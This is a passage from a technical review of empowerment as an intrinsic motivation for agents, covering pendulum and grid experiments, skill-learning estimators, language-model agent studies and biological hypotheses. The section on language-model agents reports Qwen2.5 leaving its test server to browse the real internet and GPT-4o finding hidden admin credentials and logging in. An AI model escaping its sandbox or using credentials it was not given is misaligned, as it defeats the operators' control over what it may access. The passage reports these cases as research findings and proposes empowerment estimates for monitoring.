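In the experiments so far, the agent knew the laws of motion. Jung and colleagues then had the pendulum agent learn them with Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For each action, the agent learned a separate function for each state variable to predict how that variable would change in one step. To look further ahead, it fed each prediction back in as the next starting point. This ignores the uncertainty of the earlier predictions, but Jung and colleagues considered the omission harmless over three to five steps.

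An agent that trusted this model from the start might never try anything new. Jung and colleagues therefore raised the score of uncertain states. If c is the estimated empowerment of a predicted state and N is the number of action sequences, the adjusted score is

c + w (log N − c)

where w runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. Since log N is the highest empowerment that N sequences can give, the agent treats unknown territory as if it offered complete control. This bonus for uncertainty, rather than empowerment, is what makes the agent explore.

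The agent reached the upright region after about 250 steps, within its first 500-step episode, and its behaviour settled after three episodes. R-MAX, a standard algorithm that Jung and colleagues gave an explicit reward for balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes to settle, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Once both had settled, R-MAX earned more of that reward, about 78 against the agent's 56.

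The comparison of speeds doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because the two agents also learned in different ways. R-MAX has to visit every cell, whereas Gaussian processes generalise from a few observations. Jung and colleagues attribute this difference to the balancing reward, which is the same everywhere except in a tiny region at the top. A smooth model would quickly predict the same reward everywhere, and the agent would miss the goal. Empowerment changes gradually across the states, so the agent can follow it long before reaching the top.

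### The linear-Gaussian approximation

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, reported that scoring all the pendulum's states by sampling took days for more than two steps, while their own method took less than a second. Their method also needs no list of actions, because it treats each push as a number that can take any value.

The method begins by treating the effects of the pushes as proportional to their size, which is roughly true for small pushes over a short time. Around a given state, one can then write

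S = TA + Z

where A lists the pushes, S is the resulting state, and Z is Gaussian noise. T is a matrix, and each of its entries is the change in one part of the outcome per unit of one push. One can derive T from the equations of motion or estimate it from recorded pushes and results. Salge and colleagues rescale the outcomes so that the noise has a variance of one in every direction.

A push usually affects both the pendulum's angle and its speed, so the effects of different pushes overlap. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, finds combinations of pushes that each affect only one combination of angle and speed. Each combination of pushes forms an independent channel with the combination it affects, and the channel's singular value σ is the strength of the effect. The pendulum has at most two channels, however many pushes the agent makes, because its state consists of two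 numbers.

The agent also needs a limit on how hard it can push, since with unlimited force it could make any two outcomes distinguishable. Salge and colleagues limit the "power" P, which here means the average squared size of the pushes. The agent divides this budget among its channels, and empowerment is the capacity under the best division:

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

Salge et al. and Zhao et al. print σᵢ where this formula has σᵢ², but their equation for the channel implies σᵢ².

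The best division follows a rule called water-filling. Each channel receives Pᵢ = μ − 1/σᵢ², or nothing if that number is negative, with μ chosen so that the shares add up to P. The rule works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The strongest channel is the deepest part and fills first, and weaker channels receive a share only once the water reaches them.

Suppose a state has two channels with strengths 2 and 1, and the budget is 3. The stronger channel then gets 1.875 and the weaker one 1.125. The first contributes ½ log₂ 8.5 = 1.54 bits and the second ½ log₂ 2.125 = 0.54 bits, so empowerment is 2.09 bits. An even split would give 2.06 bits. With a budget of 0.5, the stronger channel gets all of it, and empowerment falls to 0.79 bits.

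Changing the budget can also change which state is better. A second state with two channels of strength 1.6 has an empowerment of 0.71 bits with a budget of 0.5 and 2.28 bits with a budget of 3. The first state is better for a weak agent because it has the strongest single channel, and the second is better for a strong agent that can use both channels well.

Salge and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind in the pendulum. With a small budget, their controller swung it up, slowed it near the top and brought it to rest there. Small differences in empowerment between states were enough to guide the controller, since the values ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits. With a larger budget, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and in some cases the pendulum stayed there. Salge and colleagues suspect that this reflects a real change in the situation, because a strong motor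 can reach every position without first building up a swing.

The length of the time steps used to calculate empowerment also mattered. If they were too short, the pendulum either got stuck where gravity balanced the motor's upward push, or overshot the top and kept spinning. If they were too long, the assumption of proportional effects no longer held. At every level of power that Salge and colleagues tried, some step length got the pendulum to the top, so the agent's success depended on how someone had set this part of its utility function.

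### Learning the channel from images

Zhao and colleagues extended the linear method to bodies whose equations the agent doesn't know. They trained neural networks to encode observations and action sequences, and another network to produce the matrix that links the two codes in each state. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the observations and actions from their codes and in predicting the code of the later observation. Training therefore favours codes in which the effects of actions are proportional to their size, even if they aren't in the raw data. The matrix's singular values and water-filling then give the empowerment of each state, which serves as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

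With empowerment as its reward, an agent that saw only pairs of successive 64-by-64-pixel images learned to swing a pendulum up and balance it. It needed two images because one doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving. On a cart with a pole attached, the empowerment reward led to about the same final performance as rewards written for keeping the pole upright. The hardest body was the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for which Zhao and colleagues looked 64 steps ahead. The trained agent kept it standing for a 200-step test episode, whereas random actions made it fall.

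Zhao and colleagues' estimates for the pendulum closely matched what they call the ground truth, which is itself the linear approximation calculated from the known equations. The match therefore shows that the networks recovered the approximation from data, but not how close the approximation is to the true channel capacity. The swing-up is better evidence because it depends only on whether the estimates guide the agent to the top.

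Another limitation, according to Ji and colleagues, is that the method needs data with enough different action sequences from the regions of high empowerment. Because the agent collects its own data, it may underrate a promising region that it has hardly visited.

A body can also gain empowerment by changing its surroundings. In 2014, Salge and colleagues placed agents with different physical abilities in a world of movable blocks, similar to Minecraft. Each kind of body left a recognisably different landscape, and the agents also dealt with hazards and made the world more accessible to themselves. To keep the calculation manageable, Salge and colleagues tried only a random sample of the possible action sequences. Because the sample was random, agents found different solutions in the same world, which was sometimes an advantage.

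### Several agents at once

When several agents act in the same world, each can disturb the others' control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear-Gaussian method to this case. Each agent has a channel from its own actions to its own later state, and the other agents' actions enter that channel as noise. This noise depends on how the others divide their power, so each agent's best division depends on everyone else's. The agents therefore take turns applying water-filling, each treating the others' current divisions as fixed, until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own division.

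Shah and colleagues then compare an egoistic agent, which takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself, with an altruistic agent, which does the same for a particular other agent. When choosing an action, both assume that all other agents will do nothing in the next step.

The simplest group was a pair of pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled the motor of one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When both agents were egoistic and one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent usually raised its pendulum and held it up, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. With motors of similar strength, both pendulums could rise together, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent in an unequal pair. If the right-hand agent was altruistic towards the left-hand one, the left pendulum could rise even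 with a motor too weak to raise it when both agents were egoistic. Shah and colleagues counted a pendulum as up if it was within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical, so a pendulum counted as up was not always precisely balanced.

The larger group was a flock of 125 agents that moved at a constant speed and tended to turn towards the average direction of their neighbours. Without any control, such a flock soon moves in one direction. As the flock aligns, each agent's empowerment over its own direction falls, because its neighbours pull it back if it turns away. When Shah and colleagues gave each agent some control over its turning and let it seek its own empowerment, the flock formed a band containing two streams that moved in opposite directions.

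The explanation is probably the same as for the pendulum. An agent that moves with its neighbours is stable, like the hanging pendulum, because the flock corrects every deviation. An agent that moves against them is unstable, because a small turn to either side grows as the neighbours pull it round. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this explanation. They made 99 agents in a flock of 100 altruistic towards the remaining one, the leader. The 99 lined up with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

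The result also depends on what the agents sense. As Shah and colleagues recount, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) studied agents that tried to keep open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. Those agents stayed together, moved in the same direction and avoided collisions, much like real birds. Two similar ideas about keeping options open can therefore produce opposite kinds of flock. Shah and colleagues did not compare their model with observations of real animals, but propose doing so as a next step.

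### From simulation to physical robots

All of these bodies were simulated. Most things would be harder with a physical robot, but its sensors and motors are already noisy, so nobody would have to add noise to make empowerment finite.

A robot has to decide in real time, which rules out sampling methods that need minutes or hours. Listing every action is also impractical for a body with many joints. An arm with seven joints and three settings per motor has 2,187 possible actions for a single step and nearly 4.8 million sequences of two steps. The linear method avoids such a list, and Salge and colleagues concluded in 2012 that it made real-time use on robots possible. They named two problems to solve first. One was how to represent a real robot's energy limits, since the power in their formula is not physical power. The other was that when a foot hits the ground or a gripper touches an object,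 a tiny change in the movement can change the outcome abruptly, and no single matrix describes this well.

Suitable data would also be hard to collect on a robot. When Salge and colleagues estimated the pendulum's matrix from 625 evenly spaced combinations of pushes, the result was close to the one they had calculated from the equations. With 625 random combinations, the pendulum left the bottom but usually failed to settle at the top. A simulation can be reset to exactly the same state 625 times, but a robot would have to rely on records from similar situations, in which its pushes would rarely be evenly spaced.

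### Where the method fails

An agent that seeks empowerment acts on an estimate of it, so it can be drawn to states where errors in its model make its actions seem more effective than they are. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests that modelling errors may also lead the agent to prefer states where its actions increase uncertainty. This can help the agent correct its model, but it is poorly suited to tasks such as keeping a bicycle upright.

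A short horizon causes a different kind of failure. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Three-step empowerment is higher within two steps of a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger is another way to affect the world. Further away, the passenger makes no difference to the taxi's empowerment, so the taxi has no reason to drive toward the passenger. The pendulum doesn't have this problem because its empowerment changes smoothly, so the agent can tell which way to go even by looking a short way ahead. Jung and colleagues left open which properties a system needs for a short horizon to be enough.

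*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor. It measures the agent's influence on the state at a random later time, and a factor closer to 1 makes that time later on average. With a factor of 0.99, the average is about 100 steps. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but one still has to choose the factor.

Even with a perfect model and a suitable horizon, the agent will fail at a task whose goal has low empowerment. Jung and colleagues give the example of holding the pendulum at a slant. They consider this an unnatural task if nothing else is specified, but many useful tasks also have goals with low empowerment. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), a simulated gripper's estimated empowerment rises as the gripper approaches and grasps a block, then falls as it carries the block through the air, because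 it has to stay closed to hold the block. The estimate rises again when the gripper puts the block down. An agent that followed these values would have a reason to pick up objects but not to carry them.

An agent may also find a comfortable state and stay there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing agents in worlds with limited resources, where otherwise stable behaviour cannot continue indefinitely.

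The more common remedy is to add a reward for the task. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a ball that had to reach a goal through one of two tunnels, a narrow one nearby or a wider one further away. The narrow tunnel had lower empowerment because the ball kept bumping into its walls. As they gave empowerment more weight relative to the task reward, the ball increasingly preferred the wider tunnel and took longer to arrive. They chose the weights themselves, since empowerment does not determine how much delay a safer route is worth.

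## Learning empowerment and skills from experience

An agent can estimate its empowerment without a model of how the world responds to its actions. It records where it started, what it did and where it ended up, and it trains a neural network on these records to infer the action from the outcome. If the network can identify the action, the action affected the outcome.

### Guessing the action from its outcome

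The calculations so far measured how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so we get the same number by asking how much knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) connect the first term with the diversity of states the agent can reach and the second with how sure it can be of which state it will reach.

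The first term is easy to calculate because the agent sets the probabilities of its own actions. The second depends on p(a | s, s′), the probability that the agent took action a given that it went from s to s′, which we don't know. We can train a network, called the decoder, to estimate it. If q(a | s, s′) is the decoder's estimate, then

−E[log q(a | s, s′)] = H(A | S′, s) + D

where E is the average over actions and their outcomes, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the estimated probabilities. This divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the left side is never smaller than the entropy we want. Putting it in place of that entropy gives

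I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)]

This is the variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. Better predictions raise the right side, which equals the mutual information when the decoder's probabilities are correct.

Suppose an agent has four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, and presses them equally often, so that H(A | s) is 2 bits. A fully trained decoder gives the right button a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bound equals the true value of 2 bits. A half-trained decoder that gives the right button a probability of 0.7 yields 2 − 0.51 = 1.49 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every button a probability of 1/4 yields zero bits, although the agent has complete control of the lamps. If we disconnect the buttons and let the lamps light up at random, no decoder can do better than 1/4 on average, and the bound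 stays at zero however long we train the decoder. The bound can therefore underestimate the agent's influence but not overestimate it, provided that we test the decoder on enough fresh data.

The formula also doesn't contain the probability of an outcome given an action, which a model would have to supply. The agent only has to act and observe, because the outcomes it observes already occur with that probability.

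### Empowerment from pixels

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), working at Google DeepMind, turned this bound into a learning algorithm in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their decoder predicts a sequence of five actions, one at a time, from the images at its start and end. A second network, the source, sets how often the agent tries each sequence, favouring those the decoder can recover. In the simplest version, the weight of a sequence is 2 to the power of the average log₂ q.

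The two-step example on the open grid shows why this leads to empowerment. If the agent begins by trying all 25 sequences equally often, a correct decoder gives each of the five sequences that end at the starting cell a probability of 1/5. Their weights are also 1/5 each, so they add up to 1. The weights for every other reachable cell also add up to 1, so the sum of all the weights is 13, the number of reachable cells, and its logarithm is the empowerment of 3.70 bits. A third network learns to output the logarithm of this sum for any state. After training, the agent can use this network to estimate its empowerment without listing the sequences.

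The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would be infeasible here because it has to go through the possible states one by one, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰ different black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels. The computation required by the network method grows only in proportion to the horizon and the number of actions.

Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimates of empowerment in simulated rooms with at most 400 positions, small enough to calculate the exact values. In a world of two rooms, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, so the estimates ranked positions almost perfectly but were somewhat off in size. Empowerment was highest in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms.

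The next experiments used environments that change. In a room with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. An agent in a maze that was filling with lava built a wall across a corridor and survived behind it. Another agent learned to keep away from a predator. All of these agents looked only five steps ahead, and none had a task reward.

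Mohamed and Rezende argue that learning from images removes the need to choose a state representation, because the agent takes account of every object it can see. But choosing a camera still means choosing a sensor, and the preference for a movable box in the 2005 papers depended on which sensor was chosen.

The algorithm has also proved hard to use elsewhere. No code was public, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own version. It failed to find the upright position of a pendulum or the centre of a box in which a ball can roll, and its training was unstable on larger tasks.

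### Replacing actions with skills

The number of fixed action sequences grows with the horizon, and a fixed sequence can't respond to new observations, so later methods replace the sequence with a code z. The agent draws a code at random, keeps it for a while, and follows a policy π(a | s, z) that depends on both the state and the code. The behaviour each code produces is called a skill. Because a skill can respond to new observations, the capacity of the channel from codes to outcomes is a form of closed-loop empowerment.

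The decoder now has to guess the code instead of the actions, and the agent receives a reward when its behaviour gives the code away:

r = log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z) ]

Here s₀ is the state in which the skill began, s′ is a later state, and p(z) is the probability of drawing the code.

Suppose an agent starts at the centre of a cross-shaped room and has four codes, each with probability 1/4. At first it wanders the same way under every code, so the decoder can only guess, and the reward is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If code 1 happens to lead north slightly more often than the others, the decoder learns to associate north with code 1. Going north then brings a small reward under code 1 and a penalty under the other codes. These tendencies reinforce each other until each code leads to a different arm of the room. The decoder is then always right, and the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for four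 skills. If codes 3 and 4 both lead south, the decoder can't distinguish them, so each gets only 1 bit and the average falls to 1.5 bits.

Methods of this kind differ mainly in what the decoder may look at. Ji and colleagues summarise three of the best known, in each case as a mutual information to maximise:

- Variational Intrinsic Control (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2017) uses the state in which the skill ends: I(Z; S_T | S₀).
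- DIAYN, short for Diversity Is All You Need (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), uses any state that the skill visits: I(Z; S).
- DADS, or Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills (Sharma and colleagues, 2020), uses single steps: I(Z; S′ | S). It asks how much knowing the skill helps to predict the next state when one already knows the present state.

These objectives can give different values to the same pair of skills. For example, in a ring of eight cells around a pillar, one skill might take the agent a full lap clockwise and another a full lap anticlockwise. Both end where they began and visit the same cells, so the first two objectives give zero bits. DADS gives one bit, because the two skills take opposite next steps from every cell. If both skills instead stop at the far side of the pillar, the final state still reveals nothing about which skill was used. DIAYN gives 0.75 bits,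 because three of the four cells that each skill enters are on only one of the two routes. DADS gives only 0.25 bits, because the agent's position reveals the skill after the first step, so later steps add no information.

### Having options and using them

A reward of this kind measures effective empowerment, the influence that the present skills have. Potential empowerment is the influence of the best possible skills from the same state. An imperfect decoder pulls the estimate below the effective value, and imperfect skills keep the effective value below the potential one:

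decoder's bound ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The gap between effective and potential empowerment can change which state ranks higher. Before it has learned anything, the agent in the cross-shaped room has an effective empowerment of zero and a potential empowerment of 2 bits. If it were locked in a corridor with two cells and had perfectly learned to go to either one, both values would be 1 bit. An agent that ranked states by effective empowerment would therefore prefer the locked corridor.

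Skill learning and the search for empowerment also produce different behaviour when both work perfectly. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who has learned distinguishable skills walks down a different trail for each code, while one who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because all the trails start from it. Most skill-learning methods train from one fixed starting state and do not evaluate whether another would be better.

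The same work proves that, in worlds with a finite number of states, a state's potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how much an agent starting there can gain by adapting to a reward function it learns about later. This only partly answers whether high potential empowerment is useful for later tasks, because the proof assumes that the unknown rewards favour no particular direction. If the likely tasks are all of one kind, a state with high empowerment may not help with any of them.

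In continuous worlds the guarantee fails altogether, because a state can have unlimited empowerment but offer almost no ability to adapt. For example, a robot could send thousands of different codes by moving one finger by different fractions of a millimetre. A precise enough decoder would read them all, but hardly any task would depend on these tiny differences.

### Effective empowerment in language-model agents

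Effective empowerment is better suited to measuring what an existing agent does with its options. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose it as a general measure of ability for programs in which a language model chooses the actions, such as clicking on a link or calling a tool. Evaluating such an agent normally requires someone to write tasks and scoring rules, but estimating its empowerment requires only records of what the agent did and what happened next.

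These records consist of text, which makes counting outcomes unreliable because the same situation can appear in different words. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, converts each text into a short list of numbers and learns to place texts with the same meaning close together. It then uses a contrastive estimate instead of a decoder. A network receives the present text, the action and several candidate texts from later on, only one of which really followed. Training teaches it to give the real one the highest score. A second score does the same without the action. If o is the present observation and o⁺ the later one, the difference between the two scores approaches

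log [ p(o⁺ | o, a) / p(o⁺ | o) ]

and the average of this difference is the mutual information. Suppose an agent at a fork ends up equally often in each of two rooms, and its first step always reveals which one. The action then doubles the probability of the room it reaches, which contributes one bit. With a limited number of candidates, the errors in the two scores don't cancel exactly, so the estimate can even be negative.

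Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a five-by-five grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. In both, they could calculate the effective empowerment directly, and EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When a language model rephrased the observations, EELMA's typical error in the grid was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for counting.

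They also compared the agents' effective empowerment with the channel capacity computed by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agents used a smaller share of the available capacity and scored lower when the Tower of Hanoi had more disks or the grid had more boxes. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

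For a more realistic test, Song and colleagues compared four language models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of copied websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a price range. On three of the four kinds of site, empowerment rose with the task score, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page.

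High empowerment can also come from doing the wrong thing. On the Reddit copy, the model Qwen2.5 left the test server in 40 per cent of its runs and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment but not its score. Another test, τ-bench, gives an agent a customer-service role and a set of tools. For airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. For retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models made up many invalid tool calls, and each call produced its own error message, so their actions influenced what came next.

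These numbers may also reflect something other than control. Song and colleagues gave the agents goals, but the estimator isn't given those goals. A goal influences both the agent's next action and everything it does afterwards, so the next action can predict where the agent ends up even if that action changed very little. The definition of empowerment excludes this kind of common cause by having someone set the action from outside. In effect, the goal acts as a skill code. The estimate probably measures in part how consistently an agent pursues its instructions, which would help explain why it correlates with task scores.

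Song and colleagues also suggest using the estimate for monitoring. They hid the login details for a shop's administration pages somewhere on the site, and one version of GPT-4o found them and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits, although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

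### Seeking states where many skills work

SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), a method from Ji and colleagues, combines skill learning with a search for potential empowerment. It trains a potential policy and a skill policy. The potential policy acts for the first 100 steps of a run. The agent then draws a random code, and the skill policy takes over for 300 steps, or up to 900 in Crafter. A classifier learns to identify the code from the state at the switch and a later state. SEE estimates the empowerment of a state by averaging the value of eight random skills that start there, and rewards the potential policy with this average.

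The switch was essential. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, both from the usual starting state, the agent still learned skills there, but the potential policy no longer found good states reliably. It had no reliable estimates for the states it might reach.

They compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with the linear method of Zhao and colleagues. The first two tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a closed arena with a ball. In the first, empowerment covered the robot's whole state. SEE's potential policy moved the robot to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then took it in all directions. In the second, empowerment covered only the ball's position, and the robot walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In the third test, a gripper moved close to three cubes and used its skills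 to knock them about. The two older methods hardly moved the robot in the first test, and they did not reliably bring it to the ball in the second or keep the gripper near the cubes in the third.

When Ji and colleagues tried a more flexible classifier, the estimates for the ant rose but its behaviour got worse. In the ball test, the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 for the standard version. The likely reason is the finger problem, since a flexible classifier can identify codes from movements that hardly matter. To counter this, SEE adds random noise to the positions that the classifier receives, much as Jung and colleagues did with predicted outcomes.

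In Crafter, SEE collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also avoided or killed enemies, and early in training it surrounded itself with plants and tables to form a kind of house. Across many randomised worlds, it unlocked an average of 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any reward for them. The house-building is harder to judge because the evidence is selected examples, though these come from all five training runs.

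### What an untrained agent cannot see

An agent can only seek the control that it has already discovered. Suppose it has four skills and has so far stayed in one part of an arena. The classifier is well trained on this part and identifies every skill there, so the reward is 2 bits. It has no training data from the far corner, and if it gives each skill a probability of 1/4 there, the reward is zero. A skill that enters the far corner loses reward, even if the agent could have learned to control things just as well there.

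The potential policy has the same problem. A key adds nothing to the estimated empowerment of an agent that has never opened a door, because none of its skills use the key. The agent then has no reason to pick up the key, so it may never learn to open the door. Jung and colleagues dealt with this in their pendulum experiments by treating unknown states as if they offered complete control.

Ji and colleagues change the reward instead. The classifier gives the true code a score, and subtracting a term that depends on the scores of all the codes turns this score into a proper probability. The subtracted term discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out for the first 30 per cent of training, phases it in over the next 50 per cent, and applies it fully at the end. In Crafter, agents trained without the term did best, unlocking more than nine achievements, but their reward was no longer a lower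 bound on empowerment. Agents trained with the full term throughout unlocked far fewer.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded behaviour

An agent can avoid the starting problem by learning from records of other agents' behaviour, which may include behaviour it has not yet tried. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) presents a method that learns 50 skills from such records without acting. Fifty skills can give at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits of empowerment.

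The difficulty is that nobody in the records was following these skills, so the agent can't look up where they lead. The method works it out by chaining single steps together. Let p(s⁺ | s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s⁺ at a random later time, after taking action a in state s and then following a certain skill. With a discount factor γ,

p(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s⁺ = s, otherwise 0] + γ · E[p(s⁺ | s′)]

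where s′ is the next state. The random time may be now, with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise the question passes to the next state. Each recorded step supplies one link, and links from different recordings can form a route that no one ever took. The method then adjusts the skills to make their futures as different as possible, with a penalty for actions that stray too far from the recorded ones.

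The resulting maps look sensible. Empowerment peaks around the ball in the ant's arena and at the junctions of a maze, and it falls sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. The ant's empowerment rises as it approaches the ball and drops as soon as it kicks the ball away. The true values for these worlds are unknown, so the maps can only be compared with expectations.

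None of four older estimators, adapted to recorded data, produced comparable maps. A version of DADS gave the maximum value almost everywhere, and an estimator based on a different bound gave practically unlimited values. The contrastive estimator from EELMA did best of the four, but its map was noisy and showed only the coarse pattern. Part of the difference arises because three of the four measure the influence of the recorded actions rather than that of the best possible skills.

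Recorded data helps only if it is varied enough. In one dataset, the ant almost always dribbled when it was near the ball. With a strong penalty for departing from the recorded behavior, the ant dribbled in every skill too, and the map showed low empowerment at the ball's position. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the map showed a peak there instead. The ant had the same options in both cases, but the skills learned under the strong penalty were too similar to reveal them.

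### Comparisons with novelty, survival and variety

The same study used its empowerment estimates to help agents explore. The agents had to reach goals in mazes, push a ball or move a cube, and received a reward only when they succeeded. The study added a bonus for the highest empowerment reached in a run. Rewarding the current state's empowerment instead would have encouraged agents to stay in one high-empowerment state. The bonus shrank to zero by the middle of training.

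Across nine combinations of task and dataset, agents with the empowerment bonus did better than agents without it in five cases, and there was no clear difference in the other four. The study also tested Random Network Distillation, a standard novelty reward. This method trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random settings, and it rewards the agent for reaching states where the imitation is still poor, which are mostly states it has rarely visited. Adding the empowerment bonus to this reward gave better results than the novelty reward alone in the cube task, the ant maze and the maze with teleporters.

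These comparisons slightly favour the bonuses, because the reported result for each task uses the best of several weights, while the plain agent had no weight to tune. Even so, the results fit the grid-world experiment by Mantiuk and colleagues, in which an agent that combined empowerment with information gain avoided the failures of using either alone.

The evidence from Crafter is weaker. Ji and colleagues compared their 7 to 8 achievements with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method, but they took that figure from another paper instead of running the method themselves. SEE also used 0.9 additional simulated steps for every step that counted towards its training budget. A more informative comparison comes from their own experiments, where an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex things. This suggests that survival alone does not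 account for the tool-making.

Some other rewards favour a large variety of futures, whether or not the agent controls which one occurs. For example, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer's causal entropic force pushes an agent towards states with many different possible future paths. In rooms where nothing moved except the agent, Mohamed and Rezende found that empowerment was highest in the same kinds of places that this method favours, such as the middle of a room. One would expect this, because the agent can then choose any of the possible paths.

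Empowerment differs from variety when the variety arises from errors or chance. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with simple measures of variety, such as how many different states an agent visits and how evenly it spreads its visits. In τ-bench, the more capable models made fewer different tool calls. Across both kinds of task, the evenness of visits had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the task score, compared with 0.71 for empowerment. In WebArena, the correlation for empowerment across all sites together was only 0.39, but the correlations for the measures of variety were lower, from −0.04 to 0.16.

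## Do bacteria and chimpanzees act as if maximising empowerment?

The agents in the last two sections sought empowerment because people built them to. Klyubin and colleagues suspected that evolution has done something similar to living things. Their 2005 paper *Empowerment* supports this with examples of sugar, rank and money. More sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places where it might reproduce, and higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates.

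The argument is a few sentences long and includes no observations of bacteria, chimpanzees or people. Klyubin and colleagues repeat it almost word for word in their 2008 paper, again without data. The examples are still worth checking against real organisms because Jacob Cannell's 2022 proposal for AI draws on the idea that evolution has already made animals seek empowerment.

### What the hypotheses claim

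Salge and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. Under the weak form, organisms without a specific goal behave as if maximising their empowerment but need not compute it. An organism might follow simple rules that happen to lead it to states with many options. Under the strong form, the organism actually computes its empowerment, and a biologist would have to explain how a cell or a brain does this. Salge and colleagues mention the strong form for completeness but do not assert it for living things, and Klyubin and colleagues called it unlikely in 2008.

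The 2008 paper outlines how the weak form could arise. Organisms that can counteract many kinds of disturbance survive more often, so natural selection may favour those with more control. Evolution could gradually turn this general tendency into fixed drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

This sketch makes the hypothesis harder to test. A bacterium swimming towards sugar already has a specific goal, so strictly speaking the hypothesis doesn't apply to it. If hunger is a remnant of an earlier tendency to seek options, the bacterium's behaviour supports only a claim about its ancestors. The ordinary evolutionary explanation, that cells which found sugar left more descendants, predicts the same behaviour.

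The evolutionary empowerment hypothesis holds that adaptation shapes an organism's body in ways that raise its empowerment, averaged over the situations it lives in. Sensing and acting use energy, so an organism wastes resources on a sensor that never detects any effect of its actions, or on a movement whose effects it can't perceive. Fish that live in permanent darkness have little use for highly developed eyes, but they might benefit from making sounds and hearing the echoes.

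Salge and colleagues considered this hypothesis as unsettled as the behavioural one. They also warned that both may be worded too generally to test in experiments until someone applies them to a particular case. As a first step, they suggested showing that empowerment produces behaviour like that of real organisms in similar situations. The second step is to predict what an organism will do from the effect on its empowerment. This is more demanding, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

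### Evolving sensors and actions

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design parts of a simulated agent. The agent was on an endless grid, and at the centre was a source whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported only which point had the strongest.

In the first experiment, the agent could stay in its cell or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and the algorithm varied the positions of the sensor's points within a 21-by-21 square. A sensor's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment, minus 0.001 for each point the sensor used. In every generation, the five best sensors each had five mutated offspring. The algorithm ran at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each time.

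With 20 possible readings, empowerment could not exceed log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Agents that started at the source or ten cells to one side of it reached this limit. Agents that started further away had less empowerment. One that started 20 cells away along both axes had 2.81 bits, as much as seven equally likely readings would give.

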